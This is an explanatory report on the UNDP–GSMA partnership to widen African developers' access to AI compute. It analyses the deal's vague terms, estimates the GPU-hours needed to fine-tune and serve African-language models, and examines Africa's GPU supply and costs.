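# The UNDP and GSMA partnership on access to AI computing power in Africa

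## What UNDP and the GSMA signed

On 2 October 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, and the GSMA, the trade body of the world's mobile phone operators, signed a partnership to help African developers build artificial intelligence (AI) tools, including tools that work in African languages, and to turn promising trials into lasting services. The two organisations also plan to improve access to compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. They plan to do this through timbuktoo, UNDP's programme for African start-ups and young innovators, and for selected pilots, which are limited first deployments that test whether a tool works before it is offered widely.

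Press accounts of the agreement are only a few paragraphs long, so interpreting it depends largely on the exact wording and on what the two organisations are normally able to do.

### The two organisations

UNDP works with governments on poverty, inequality and climate change, and answers to an Executive Board of UN member states. In a joint announcement from the GSMA (2021), it said its network of experts and partners covered 170 countries. Its money comes from voluntary contributions, chiefly from governments, and donors earmark most of it for particular countries or projects. UNDP would therefore usually have to find a donor, a company or a host government to pay for any chips or rented computers it promised.

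The GSMA is a business association that in 2021 counted more than 750 mobile operators and almost 400 other companies as members, including handset makers, software firms and equipment suppliers. Most of its income comes from members' fees and trade fairs such as MWC Barcelona, and aid agencies and foundations give it grants for development work. The GSMA runs no mobile network, and its signature does not oblige MTN, Orange or any other member to carry a service or lend a computer. Operators must still agree to anything it promises on the industry's behalf.

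### Compute and how developers use it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with what a user types or says. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers, often many billions of times. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic, and engineers measure it in operations or in hours of chip time.

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on a screen, because both jobs require many simple calculations at once. The usual unit for pricing and allocating compute is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU used for one hour. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* gives an example from Zindi, an African platform for data scientists. Few of its users pay for GPUs in a provider's data centre, and most of those who do can afford about $1,000 a month,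 which buys roughly two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. That is about 60 GPU-hours a month, at nearly $17 each. The price looks high for one older chip, and UNDP may have meant a machine with several GPUs, so the example is a better guide to how tight these budgets are than to the price of a GPU-hour.

Training sets a model's parameters. To train a language model, a computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs weeks or months.

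Fine-tuning takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further on a smaller set of data, such as recordings of Hausa speech with their transcripts. Because the existing parameters capture much of what the model needs, fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute required to train a model from scratch. For a language with little text online, collecting the data can be harder than getting the computing time.

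Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Each request takes little compute, but requests continue for as long as the service exists, and total use and the bill grow with the number of users. An offer of "access to compute" could mean a single allotment of GPU-hours, which could be enough to fine-tune a model, or the continuing supply that a working service needs.

### The four undertakings

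The fullest press account is Tanner's *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa's AI ecosystem*, which the trade site Developing Telecoms published on 5 October. Tanner lists four undertakings, all shared by the two organisations. Tanner does not say which organisation will do which work, so readers can only infer a division from what each has to offer.

The partners will first "mobilize talent and expertise in their respective networks". Tanner lists University Innovation Pods (UniPods), AI labs, universities and "other ecosystem partners". UniPods are workshop and start-up spaces that UNDP supports at African public universities, so UNDP is clearly contributing those. No one has said which partner will bring the labs and the other universities. A natural reading is that UNDP will open the UniPods to joint projects and the GSMA will find engineers and contacts among its members, but a joint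 event or a shared list of experts would also fit the wording.

UNDP and the GSMA will also work through timbuktoo to "improve access to compute infrastructure for priority AI pilots". Africell, a mobile operator that supports some of the UniPods, describes timbuktoo as a series of programmes to boost investment in African founders and start-ups, with policy labs and industry hubs in several large cities as well as the UniPods. Compute is thus one part of a much wider programme. UNDP's duty is clearer than the GSMA's, because UNDP runs timbuktoo and would presumably administer any compute provided. The GSMA could bring in a member with spare data-centre capacity, raise money, or simply nominate pilots.

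"Improve access" is also vague. It could mean free time on a compute node (a small installation of GPUs in one country that local users share), cloud credits (prepaid or donated allowances for renting computers in a provider's data centre), a discount, or help applying to someone else's scheme. These are worth very different amounts to a start-up. In the same sentence, the partners undertake to connect African talent to "real-world AI applications", which sounds more like placements or introductions than computing time.

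Under the third undertaking, the partners will support the deployment of locally developed tools, which means making them available through an app, a phone line or text messages and keeping them running. The GSMA can contribute most here. Angela Wamola, its head of Africa, said in the joint statement that the mobile industry should help local tools "reach the people and businesses that can benefit from them". The GSMA can make introductions and argue the case, but each operator still decides whether to carry a particular service and at what price. UNDP's country offices deal with ministries, which may be the most likely customers for a health or farming tool, though Tanner mentions no such role.

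The fourth and weakest commitment is to "identify pathways for long-term sustainability and scale". The partners could meet it by writing a plan for each pilot, and neither organisation undertakes to pay for anything once a pilot ends. Wamola went further when she said that the partnership "will help African innovators move from promising pilots towards sustainable services", but her statement expresses the GSMA's hope and adds no obligation to the terms.

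All of these undertakings describe effort, and none sets a result that an outsider could check. The wording allows UNDP and the GSMA to do a fair amount of work under each of them without giving any pilot a single GPU-hour. That seems unlikely, because compute is the most tangible item on the list and the partners would have little reason to mention it if they had nothing specific in mind.

### Compute, languages or pilots

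Reporters disagreed about the agreement's main purpose. In *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, a report for the news site iAfrica, Whitehead (2026) called compute access "the Stated Priority" in the headline. The summary in Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation* describes "a focus on advancing African language models". The title of UNDP's own release, listed on its *Artificial intelligence/Machine learning* page as "UNDP and GSMA partner to scale African-led AI innovation", mentions neither.

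In the terms as Tanner reports them, "priority" refers to pilots, some of which will come first in the queue for compute. It does not rank compute against talent, deployment or long-term funding. Compute is the scarce and expensive item among the four, and for many start-ups it would be the main attraction. Whitehead's headline is therefore defensible as a judgement about what matters most in the deal, but it goes further than Tanner's wording does in describing what the partners stated.

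Tanner's account mentions African languages twice, once in the general aim of the partnership and once in the "ultimate goal" that he attributes to Wamola. Both times they follow the word "including", as an example of something broader, and they appear in none of the four undertakings. Telecompaper's "language models" is also narrower than Tanner's "AI in African languages". A team could build a Swahili advice line on a foreign company's model without advancing any language model. The difference affects the compute that a team would ask for, since improving a model takes training or fine-tuning, while an advice line mostly uses inference. The GSMA (2025) had announced the previous October that it was collaborating with several operators on African language models, and Telecompaper may have had that work in mind.

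Telecompaper also describes the partners as turning early pilots into "commercially viable services", while Wamola spoke of "sustainable" ones. A service could be sustainable without making a profit, for example if a health ministry paid for a diagnostic tool every year. Tanner's version of the terms doesn't require pilots to make money.

The reported terms therefore best fit a fairly general reading, in which the partners want to move local AI tools from trial to regular service and will help a selected few with compute during that transition. Their most common example is tools in African languages.

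### Money, places and dates

Tanner's summary of the terms gives the date, the parties, the programme through which compute is to be provided, and one named network, the UniPods. It does not mention a budget, a number of GPU-hours, specific countries, criteria for choosing pilots, a timetable or a duty to report. UNDP and the GSMA may still have settled these matters, because this is a trade-press summary and the partners' release or the signed document may cover some of what it omits.

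The missing budget is the biggest obstacle to judging the compute undertaking, because without a figure no one can tell whether the partnership adds compute or renames capacity that timbuktoo already offers. A stated quantity of compute would help almost as much. Either sixty or sixty thousand GPU-hours per pilot would improve access for a team that has none, but only the larger amount would change what most teams can attempt.

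The word "priority" implies that somebody chooses, and the choice could depend on who makes it. An operator might favour tools that bring traffic to its network or customers to its payment service. A government might prefer tools that fit a national plan, and UNDP has its own development goals to serve. UniPods are in particular universities in particular countries, and the reported terms do not make clear whether a start-up with no UniPod nearby could apply.

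UNDP has been more specific about a smaller deal with Africell, a mobile company. In announcing the agreement in January, UNDP (2026) named the two countries that would benefit, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. It said Africell would supply the UniPods there with high-speed internet, portable 4G routers and "Internet of Things" devices, meaning sensors and other equipment that connect to a network. Anyone who visits one of those UniPods can check whether the routers arrived. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GSMA, because Africell was giving its own goods and services, whereas a trade body has to collect contributions from others. Still, it suggests that the compute undertaking may stay vague until a particular operator, cloud company or donor signs up to supply something.

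### Earlier agreements between the two

UNDP and the GSMA had worked together for at least five years before October 2026, mostly on events and training. In March 2021 the GSMA announced an "Impact Partnership" around that summer's MWC Barcelona and its start-up event, 4YFN. UNDP would host sessions and produce digital content on how mobile services can support development. The partners also planned an online discussion of internet access as a human right and a mentoring programme for 20 women-led start-ups in the Arab States. International experts would advise the founders on strategy, marketing, fundraising and management.

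When the GSMA (2022) announced an extension of the partnership the following February, it reported that the first round of mentoring had benefited 21 start-ups from 12 countries, one more than planned. Eight of the entrepreneurs, from countries including Algeria, Morocco, Somalia and Sudan, were due to present their businesses in Barcelona. The two organisations had therefore chosen a small group of start-ups and supported them, which is roughly what a scheme for "priority AI pilots" would require. The number of participants does not measure whether the advice helped them to survive or grow.

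In the extension, the partners promised a second round of mentoring and more conference sessions. In one session, with the operator Orange, they planned to urge mobile companies to adopt measures of digital inclusion that the GSMA was developing with UNDP's support. The GSMA published its announcement four days before the conference opened, so it describes the plans for 2022 but not their results.

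By February 2026 the two organisations had turned to AI. UNDP's Egypt office and the GSMA held a two-day training programme on AI governance in Cairo for senior officials and regulators from Egypt, Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan. GSMA experts taught it, using materials that included a "Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap", which institutions can use to assess how ready they are to adopt AI responsibly. The GSMA's account (2026), issued at the launch, gives no attendance figure and doesn't cover what the officials did afterwards. It places the training under a UNDP–GSMA Memorandum of Understanding, a type of document that usually records shared intentions without creating enforceable duties. Tanner calls the October agreement a "strategic partnership", which doesn't establish whether it is legally binding.

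The activities in these earlier announcements needed staff time, conference space and the goodwill of outside experts, which the two organisations can arrange fairly cheaply. Compute, by contrast, requires somebody to buy the chips or rent them for every hour that a pilot uses.

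## How much compute an AI pilot needs

A team can estimate how many GPU-hours its pilot needs before renting any chips, and the number varies widely between pilots. Some useful tools need no GPU. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) describes simple programs that sort African-language texts into categories, such as news topics, and train in 0.1 to 6 seconds per language on two ordinary processor cores. A model that writes or translates Hausa needs far more computing power.

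### The training formula

For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb that *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls the standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

An operation is one multiplication or addition. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before training.

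The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with size, uses the same breakdown. Its fuller formula includes a term that grows with passage length, but for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2,000-token passages, that term adds less than a tenth to the total.

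Each pass over the same text counts toward the compute total, as in the fine-tuning estimates of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Repetition is common with African languages because there is so little text. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted open models to 20 African languages and trained on their 258 million tokens of Yoruba four times.

D also depends on the tokenizer. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports an average of 2.8 tokens per word for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu, while English usually takes fewer than two. The paper estimates that doubling the tokens quadruples training time, on the assumption that compute grows with the square of the passage length. Under the formula, compute only doubles, which is more accurate for passages of ordinary length because most of the arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The effect was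 smaller in the runs by Yu and colleagues. Their Llama model needed 7,406 training steps and their larger Gemma model 6,000, probably because Llama's tokenizer split the same text into more tokens.

### A worked example

Eight billion parameters is a common size for models that anyone can download. For fine-tuning all the parameters of such a model on 1 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (48 followed by 18 zeros).

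An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a rated peak of almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is reasonable but slightly optimistic. At that speed the job takes 120,000 seconds, or about 33 GPU-hours. It costs about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour, though actual rents vary a good deal.

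Most African languages have less than a billion tokens of text online. Yu and colleagues collected 500 million tokens for Hausa, 92 million for Tswana and 1.4 million for Kikuyu. A single GPU would need less than three minutes to make one pass over the Kikuyu text.

Training the same model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much compute, about 33,000 GPU-hours or $100,000. That is still modest by current standards. According to *ÜberWeb*, Qwen3-8B, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $3.5 million at the same speed and price. A team that fine-tunes Qwen3-8B does not have to pay for that training.

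Training a model from scratch takes little compute if the model is very small. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a 125-million-parameter model for South African languages that was trained on five passes through about 3.8 billion tokens. By the formula, that takes roughly 10 GPU-hours. But using so little compute limits what a model can learn. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports on a project in Tamil, an Indian language with far more text than Kikuyu, and compares a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with one adapted from Google's Gemma. The adapted model answered more everyday questions well, while the model trained from scratch scored close to chance on tests of knowledge. The two differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the amount of training data was the cause. Still, most pilots would do better to start from an existing model.

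Serving a model costs more than fine-tuning it. One GPU left on for a year (8,760 hours) costs about $26,000 at the assumed price, as much as 260 fine-tuning runs at $100 each.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run, but teams rarely succeed on the first attempt. Before their final runs, Yu and colleagues tried eight learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), three passage lengths, four schedules for reducing the learning rate, and several mixtures of data. They ran most of these trials on a 4-billion-parameter model. For models with 12 billion or more parameters, they relied on rules of thumb because an exhaustive search was infeasible even with up to 64 H100s. If a pilot team tried 20 settings in full-length runs, its $100 job would cost $2,000. Short trials on a small model cost much less, though the best settings for a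 small model may not suit a larger one.

Few projects report their total spending. *Agaram 2.5B* puts the Tamil project's spending on its two models at about $13,900, including $10,100 covered by donated credits. The team did much of the later training and testing on two machines it already owned, so a team without such machines would have had to spend more.

Preparing data also takes staff and computing time. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) built language models for about 40 languages of Uganda, many of which have little text online. They scanned printed books and adapted a speech recogniser to transcribe more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. They also trained a separate 3.3-billion-parameter translation model to produce extra text in the languages that had the least. The GPU-hours they report for the final models don't include any of this work.

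The formula is a poor guide to the compute needed for speech. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns each second of sound into 50 frames, which are roughly equivalent to tokens. Two hundred hours of speech makes 36 million frames, so one pass through the 809-million-parameter version should take a GPU well under an hour. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, fine-tuned that version on 200 hours of speech per language. This took an average of 26 hours per language on a machine with eight GPUs. Repeated passes and the padding of short clips may explain part of the gap. The team also found that ordinary processors, which convert the sound into a form that Whisper can use, slowed the work by keeping the GPUs waiting, which costs as much as using them. The delay was so great that the team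 did not try larger amounts of speech.

Some teams add a further stage that trains the model on its own output. Hu, Ouma and colleagues (2026), in *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages*, first fine-tuned a larger Whisper model on 7,412 hours of speech in 51 African languages. They then had it produce ten transcripts of each of 15,285 clips and rewarded the better ones. On recordings from Ugandan call centres, radio phone-ins and public offices, this second stage cut the share of wrong words from 42.3% to 39.7%. The formula covers the compute for adjusting the model in this stage, but a team has to add the compute for generating the transcripts.

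### Memory

A pilot may have enough GPU-hours and still need more memory than one chip has. In full fine-tuning, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes of memory. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, the latest calculated correction, takes another 2. A more precise copy of the parameter takes 4. The usual training method, AdamW, also keeps two running averages of past corrections, which take 8. For 8 billion parameters that comes to 128 gigabytes (GB), more than the 80 GB an H100 normally has, and the intermediate results of each calculation take up additional memory.

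Training can also be divided among several GPUs. Akera and colleagues used software called DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which gives each GPU a share of the parameters, gradients and averages. At 16 bytes per parameter, their 14-billion-parameter model would need 224 GB and their 32-billion-parameter model 512 GB. They used four H200s for the smaller model and eight for the larger. H200s are newer chips with 141 GB each, and the team may have needed that many for memory as much as for speed.

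Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory than training all of a model's parameters. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The parameters are stored in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, for example, holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the large one, and trains only their 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. (The 16 is the "rank", and a team can choose a higher one.) Frozen parameters need no gradients or averages, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, plus about 1 GB for the additions and some room for intermediate results. That fits easily on an 80 GB chip and, with care, on a 24 GB one.

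Storing the frozen parameters at lower precision reduces memory use further. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model takes up about 4 GB, and a good gaming card can hold it during fine-tuning. The rounding can reduce accuracy somewhat, and converting the numbers back for each calculation takes some time. Discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed also saves memory. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) describes speech models whose developers combined this technique with 16-bit numbers, on GPUs with 24 to 80 GB of memory.

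LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. The computer still runs every token forward and backward through the frozen parameters and skips only the calculation of their corrections. This reduces the 6 in the formula to about 4 and the worked example to about 22 GPU-hours. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training published models, also includes the frozen parameters in its formula, weighted separately.

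Training only a small part of a model can also make it less accurate on data unlike its training data. Muchai and colleagues tested this with MMS, a speech recogniser from Meta, by training a small add-on for Kikuyu and leaving the rest of the model frozen. When they included farming speech in the training data, the character error rate fell from 33% to 21% on similar recordings but rose from 32% to 56% on farming recordings from a different source. The team also trained all the speech components of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and its errors fell on both kinds of recording.

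### What African-language models have used

The three projects below reported both their hardware and their training time.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueLlama (Yu and colleagues) | 8 billion | about 25 billion tokens | 64 H100s, 18.1 hours | 1,156 | average on seven tests rose from 35.3 to 49.4 |
| AfriqueQwen (Yu and colleagues) | 8 billion | same text | 64 H100s, 18.3 hours | 1,171 | rose from 33.5 to 59.1 |
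| AfriqueQwen (Yu and colleagues) | 14 billion | same text | 64 H100s, 31.1 hours | 1,990 | rose from 40.3 to 63.6 |
| Sunflower (Akera and colleagues) | 14 billion | 0.75 billion characters | 4 H200s, about 6 hours | 24 | translation into English scored 0.419 |
| Sunflower (Akera and colleagues) | 32 billion | same text | 8 H200s, about 8 hours | 64 | scored 0.435 |
| Phi-4, one language (Muchai and colleagues) | 0.9 billion for speech | 200 hours of speech | 4 A100s, 6 hours | 24 | 21% of characters wrong in Kikuyu |
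| Whisper, one language (Muchai and colleagues) | 0.8 billion | 200 hours of speech | 8 A100s, 26 hours | 208 | 71% wrong in Kikuyu |

AfriqueLlama is the cleanest test of the formula. It trained for 7,406 steps of roughly 4 million tokens, or about 30 billion tokens by Llama's own tokenizer, for which the formula gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Yu and colleagues give the same figure, but probably from much the same calculation, so the training time is a more useful check. At the assumed speed the run should have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours. It took 1,156, because each H100 performed only about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed the worked example would take 40 GPU-hours and cost $120.

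Sunflower's paper gives its data in characters. If a token averages 2.5 characters, which is a guess, the text comes to 300 million tokens, and the formula gives about 18 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. The actual figures were 24 and 64. Adding half to the formula's estimate would therefore be fairly safe for text, but for speech a team would do better to time a short trial.

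More GPU-hours did not reliably produce a better model. The two 8-billion-parameter models from Yu and colleagues used almost the same amount of compute but scored nearly ten points apart, because one started from Qwen and the other from Llama. Phi-4 made less than a third as many errors as Whisper in Kikuyu with about a ninth of the GPU-hours, assuming each job used all the GPUs on its machine. That comparison understates Whisper's performance, because Whisper tends to get stuck repeating itself and the team did not correct this. Hu and colleagues got good results from a larger Whisper model with far more data.

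The main stage of training the two Sunflower models cost about $70 and $190 at the assumed price. On average, they translated Ugandan languages better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, which scored 0.408 when translating into English. But on general-knowledge questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger Sunflower model scored 41.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 64.8%. Commercial models have improved a lot since, so a pilot team should test the current ones before training its own. With good data, a few dozen GPU-hours can produce a useful translator but are unlikely to produce a good general assistant.

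### Training time and serving time

Answering a user takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, the approximation used in *LLMCarbon* (2023), because it doesn't need the backward pass used in training. Suppose that 1,000 people each send ten requests a day to an 8-billion-parameter model, and that each question and its answer total 500 tokens. That makes 5 million tokens a day, or 200 seconds of work at the speed in the worked example. The GPU is slower when writing answers, since it has to read the whole model from memory for each new token. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would be busy for only about half an hour a day. The team would still pay for the other 23 and a half hours, because the GPU has to be available whenever a question arrives.

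Small pilots therefore have good reason to share chips. At 16 GB each, four such models fit on one 80 GB chip with memory to spare. A team can also avoid idle time by paying a commercial provider by the token, but then it pays for the tokenizer's inefficiency. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that a model's developers fix the number of tokens per word when they train it, and that the user bears the cost on every request. A Zulu service that needs twice as many tokens as an English one costs twice as much to run at the same price per token.

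Some speech tools can run without a GPU once trained. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognisers for 19 African languages and timed them on a single processor thread. A compact model ran about four times faster than real time in 3.2 GB of memory and got 35.0% of words wrong on average. The most accurate model got 31.5% wrong, but it ran four to five times slower than real time and needed 10.5 GB. For a phone service on a tight budget, 3.5 extra errors per hundred words might be acceptable if it avoids renting a GPU, though the team considers the error rates too high for uses such as healthcare without further checks.

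A compute programme such as timbuktoo would have to treat training a model and running a service differently. Training can wait in a queue, run at night, and take place in another country if the data is allowed to leave. It needs several linked GPUs for a few hours or days, then none until the next version is trained. A service has to respond at any hour, so it needs a small amount of computing capacity that stays on, a reliable connection and someone to restart it when it fails.

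Suppose the partnership supported twenty pilots and gave each 500 GPU-hours, enough to fine-tune a model of moderate size and run a fair number of experiments. One server with eight GPUs could supply all 10,000 hours in a little over seven weeks. If a pilot used its 500 hours to serve users instead, it could run a single GPU continuously for about three weeks.

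## How much compute Africa has, and whether it is the main obstacle

One server with eight GPUs could handle the training for twenty modest pilots, and Africa has many times that number of GPUs. But no one has a complete count, and start-ups cannot get time on most of the GPUs on record.

### The Africa Compute Tracker

The most detailed public record of Africa's compute is the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map that Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues present in *Take the Train* (2025). The team searched manufacturers' reports, academic papers, government records and industry partnerships for systems that can perform more than 0.2 petaFLOPS (200 trillion operations a second), a threshold low enough to include Africa's smaller machines. The map shows only the best type of GPU and the highest capacity in each country as of September 2025, so its figures cannot be added up to get a continental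 total.

Manouan and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries. Most of the continent's capacity is in ordinary processors that do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. The team's own table of machines with GPUs has five entries.

| Country | Machine | GPUs | Stated speed (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | DGX A100 (2020) | 8 A100s | 5.0 |
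| Morocco | Toubkal (2020) | about 20 A100s and 12 H100s, added later | 3.15 before the additions |
| South Africa | Lengau (2016) | 36 V100s | 1.03 |
| Senegal | Taouey (2019) | 48 V100s | 0.54 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | unnamed (2018) | 24 K80s | 0.32 |

That makes about 148 GPUs, of which only 40 are A100s or H100s. AfriqueLlama took 64 H100s to train. The V100s and K80s can still run small models, but some techniques that save time and memory, such as FlashAttention, need newer chips.

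Manouan and colleagues compare the African machines with Nvidia's DGX B200, a single server that they rate at 72 to 144 petaFLOPS. These figures exaggerate the gap because they mix two kinds of measurement. Supercomputer rankings are based on calculations with high-precision numbers, while Nvidia rates its AI servers on lower-precision ones, which the same chip can process many times faster. For example, the team ranks Lengau below a single DGX-2, a 2018 server with 16 V100 chips, although Lengau has 36. Counting chips by type is safer than comparing these speeds.

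The tracker relies on public information, and the team acknowledges that many government and private systems are poorly documented. It also leaves out sites under construction and counts only Nvidia's chips. Private facilities can change the total quickly. Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026) reports that the technology company Cassava had 3,000 GPUs operating in South Africa by mid-2026. That is about twenty times as many as in the whole table. The table is therefore a guide to public research machines and is of little use for estimating commercial supply.

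Manouan and colleagues sort the barriers to AI in sub-Saharan Africa into four classes: infrastructure (chip supply, US export limits and electricity), accessibility (payment methods, exchange rates and the delay in reaching distant servers), governance (national AI policies and data rules that are inconsistent) and human capital (the shortage of people with scientific and technical training). They do not measure how much each class matters. Their account of the export limits is also out of date, because the US government moved in May 2025 to drop the tiered limits they describe.

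### The claim of less than 1%

Articles about African AI often state that the continent has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. The claim appears in the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025), alongside Africa's 18% share of the world's population. It goes back to at least April 2021, when *Data centres are a growing investment opportunity in Africa*, by the property consultancy Knight Frank, credited it to the market research firm Xalam Analytics.

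Newer estimates of Africa's data centre capacity roughly agree. The Africa Data Centres Association counts 360 megawatts (MW) in operation, or 0.6% of the world total (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*). Guy Zibi, who runs Xalam, estimates 500 to 600 MW (Okonji, 2026, *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity*). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, estimates about 500 MW, or 1% of the world total (The Guardian Nigeria, *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*). The estimates may differ because they include different kinds of building. The association also counts 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. If companies build all of it, capacity will more than triple, but the association forecasts that Africa's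 share will stay at about 0.6% because other regions are building just as fast (Radio Algérie, 2026, *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030*).

A data centre's capacity in megawatts measures how much electricity its computers can draw. Most of those computers may be storing bank records or running websites, and some belong to companies that would never rent them out. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 3,000 of these GPUs would need less than 4 MW, about 1% of the association's total. Africa could therefore double its stock of GPUs with hardly any change in its data-centre capacity, or add 100 MW of data storage without gaining any GPUs.

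Zibi's estimate that Africa has about 0.2% of the world's AI compute is more relevant to a pilot, though Okonji does not explain how Xalam reached it. Even from that share, we can infer little about whether a particular team can get 500 GPU-hours, because the world's stock is so large that a tiny fraction of it could cover many pilots.

### The claim of 5%

In November 2024 UNDP published a guest post whose title claims that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. It was written by Alexander Tsado, a co-founder of Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Celina Lee, a founder of Zindi. They based the figure on data about how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi used compute. One percent had GPUs in their offices, and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, usually with credits or venture capital. The other 95% used either Google Colab, which offers limited free GPU time, or laptops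 without GPUs.

The post does not describe asking these people what they needed. A student who enters a Zindi contest on crop yields may need only a laptop, but would still be counted in the 95%. That figure could also be too low, since most of the paying 4% could afford only about two hours a day. Zindi's users are not a random sample of African AI developers. Tsado and Lee also had an interest in finding a shortage, because they were proposing a $15 million investment in shared GPU clusters.

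Manouan and colleagues repeat the 5% figure without a new count, so it still describes only one platform in 2024. They also cite a more direct measure of need from the Africa Green Compute Coalition, a UNDP-led group that has documented demand for 7 million GPU-hours for training. If that is one year's demand, about 800 GPUs running continuously could meet it, which is roughly a quarter of the number Cassava has in South Africa. On those figures, the shortage has at least as much to do with price and access as with the number of GPUs on the continent.

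### Why an hour of GPU time costs so much

An African university that wanted its own server with eight H100s would pay $300,000 to $500,000, according to Manouan and colleagues. The dollar price is similar everywhere, but incomes vary. According to the GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, one GPU costs 75% of annual GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per head is around $2,000, so the GSMA must have meant a card costing about $1,500, closer to a gaming card than to an H100. The same article gives prices of up to $40,000 for Nvidia's most powerful chips, or about twenty years of Kenya's GDP per head.

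Import taxes raise the cost further, and the GSMA names Ethiopia as a country where they are high. A 20% duty, for example, would add $80,000 to the price of a $400,000 server.

The server draws 10 kilowatts day and night. Nearly all of that turns into heat, and the cooling system uses more electricity to remove it. If cooling and other losses take another 4 kilowatts and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill is about $18,000 a year, within the $10,000 to $30,000 that Manouan and colleagues estimate. That is only about 26 cents per GPU-hour if the chips are in constant use.

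Power cuts can be a bigger problem than the price of power. A training run interrupted by a power cut loses all progress since the last saved copy, and servers on battery power soon overheat if the cooling has failed. The owner so needs backup power for the cooling as well as the computers, usually from diesel generators, which are expensive to run. Manouan and colleagues cite a survey by the research network Afrobarometer that found fewer than half of Africans had electricity from a reliable grid connection.

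Staff can cost far more than electricity. The team budgets $120,000 to $200,000 a year for specialists to look after the machine, and estimates the full three-year cost at $800,000 to $1 million.

The cost of a GPU-hour depends on how much people use the server. Eight GPUs provide about 210,000 GPU-hours over three years. If the total cost is $900,000, each hour used costs about $4.30 if the chips are always in use, $6.60 if they are in use 65% of the time, and $17 if they are in use a quarter of the time. The owner has to pay for the chips and most of the staff whether or not anyone uses the server. A facility that raises its prices to cover idle hours may lose more users and have even more idle hours.

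Manouan and colleagues conclude that buying becomes cheaper than renting once utilisation exceeds 60 to 70%. By the arithmetic above, that is true only if rent is about $6.60 per GPU-hour, close to the $6.98 they list for Microsoft in December 2025. Buying would never pay off against the $2 to $3 that specialist firms charged. Much of the difference arises because the calculation assigns whole salaries to one server. A centre with fifty servers and the same few engineers would have much lower costs per hour, as would one that paid lower local salaries.

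Renting from abroad avoids most of these costs but has other difficulties. Cloud companies generally ask for an international bank card, and in 2021 only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many debit cards also work, so more people can pay than that figure suggests, but few cloud companies accept mobile money, which many Africans use instead of a bank. Large providers also charge for moving data out of their systems, which can add 20 to 40% to a monthly bill. Manouan and colleagues warn that these providers may put requests for many H100s on a waiting list, especially when the requests come from Africa.

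Cloud providers normally bill in dollars, while local start-ups earn naira or shillings. During 2026 the naira traded at roughly 1,350 to 1,520 to the dollar, according to Spheron, so a $2,000 training job could have cost between 2.7 million and 3.04 million naira. In Ethiopia, restrictions on foreign currency make it hard to pay for cloud services at all.

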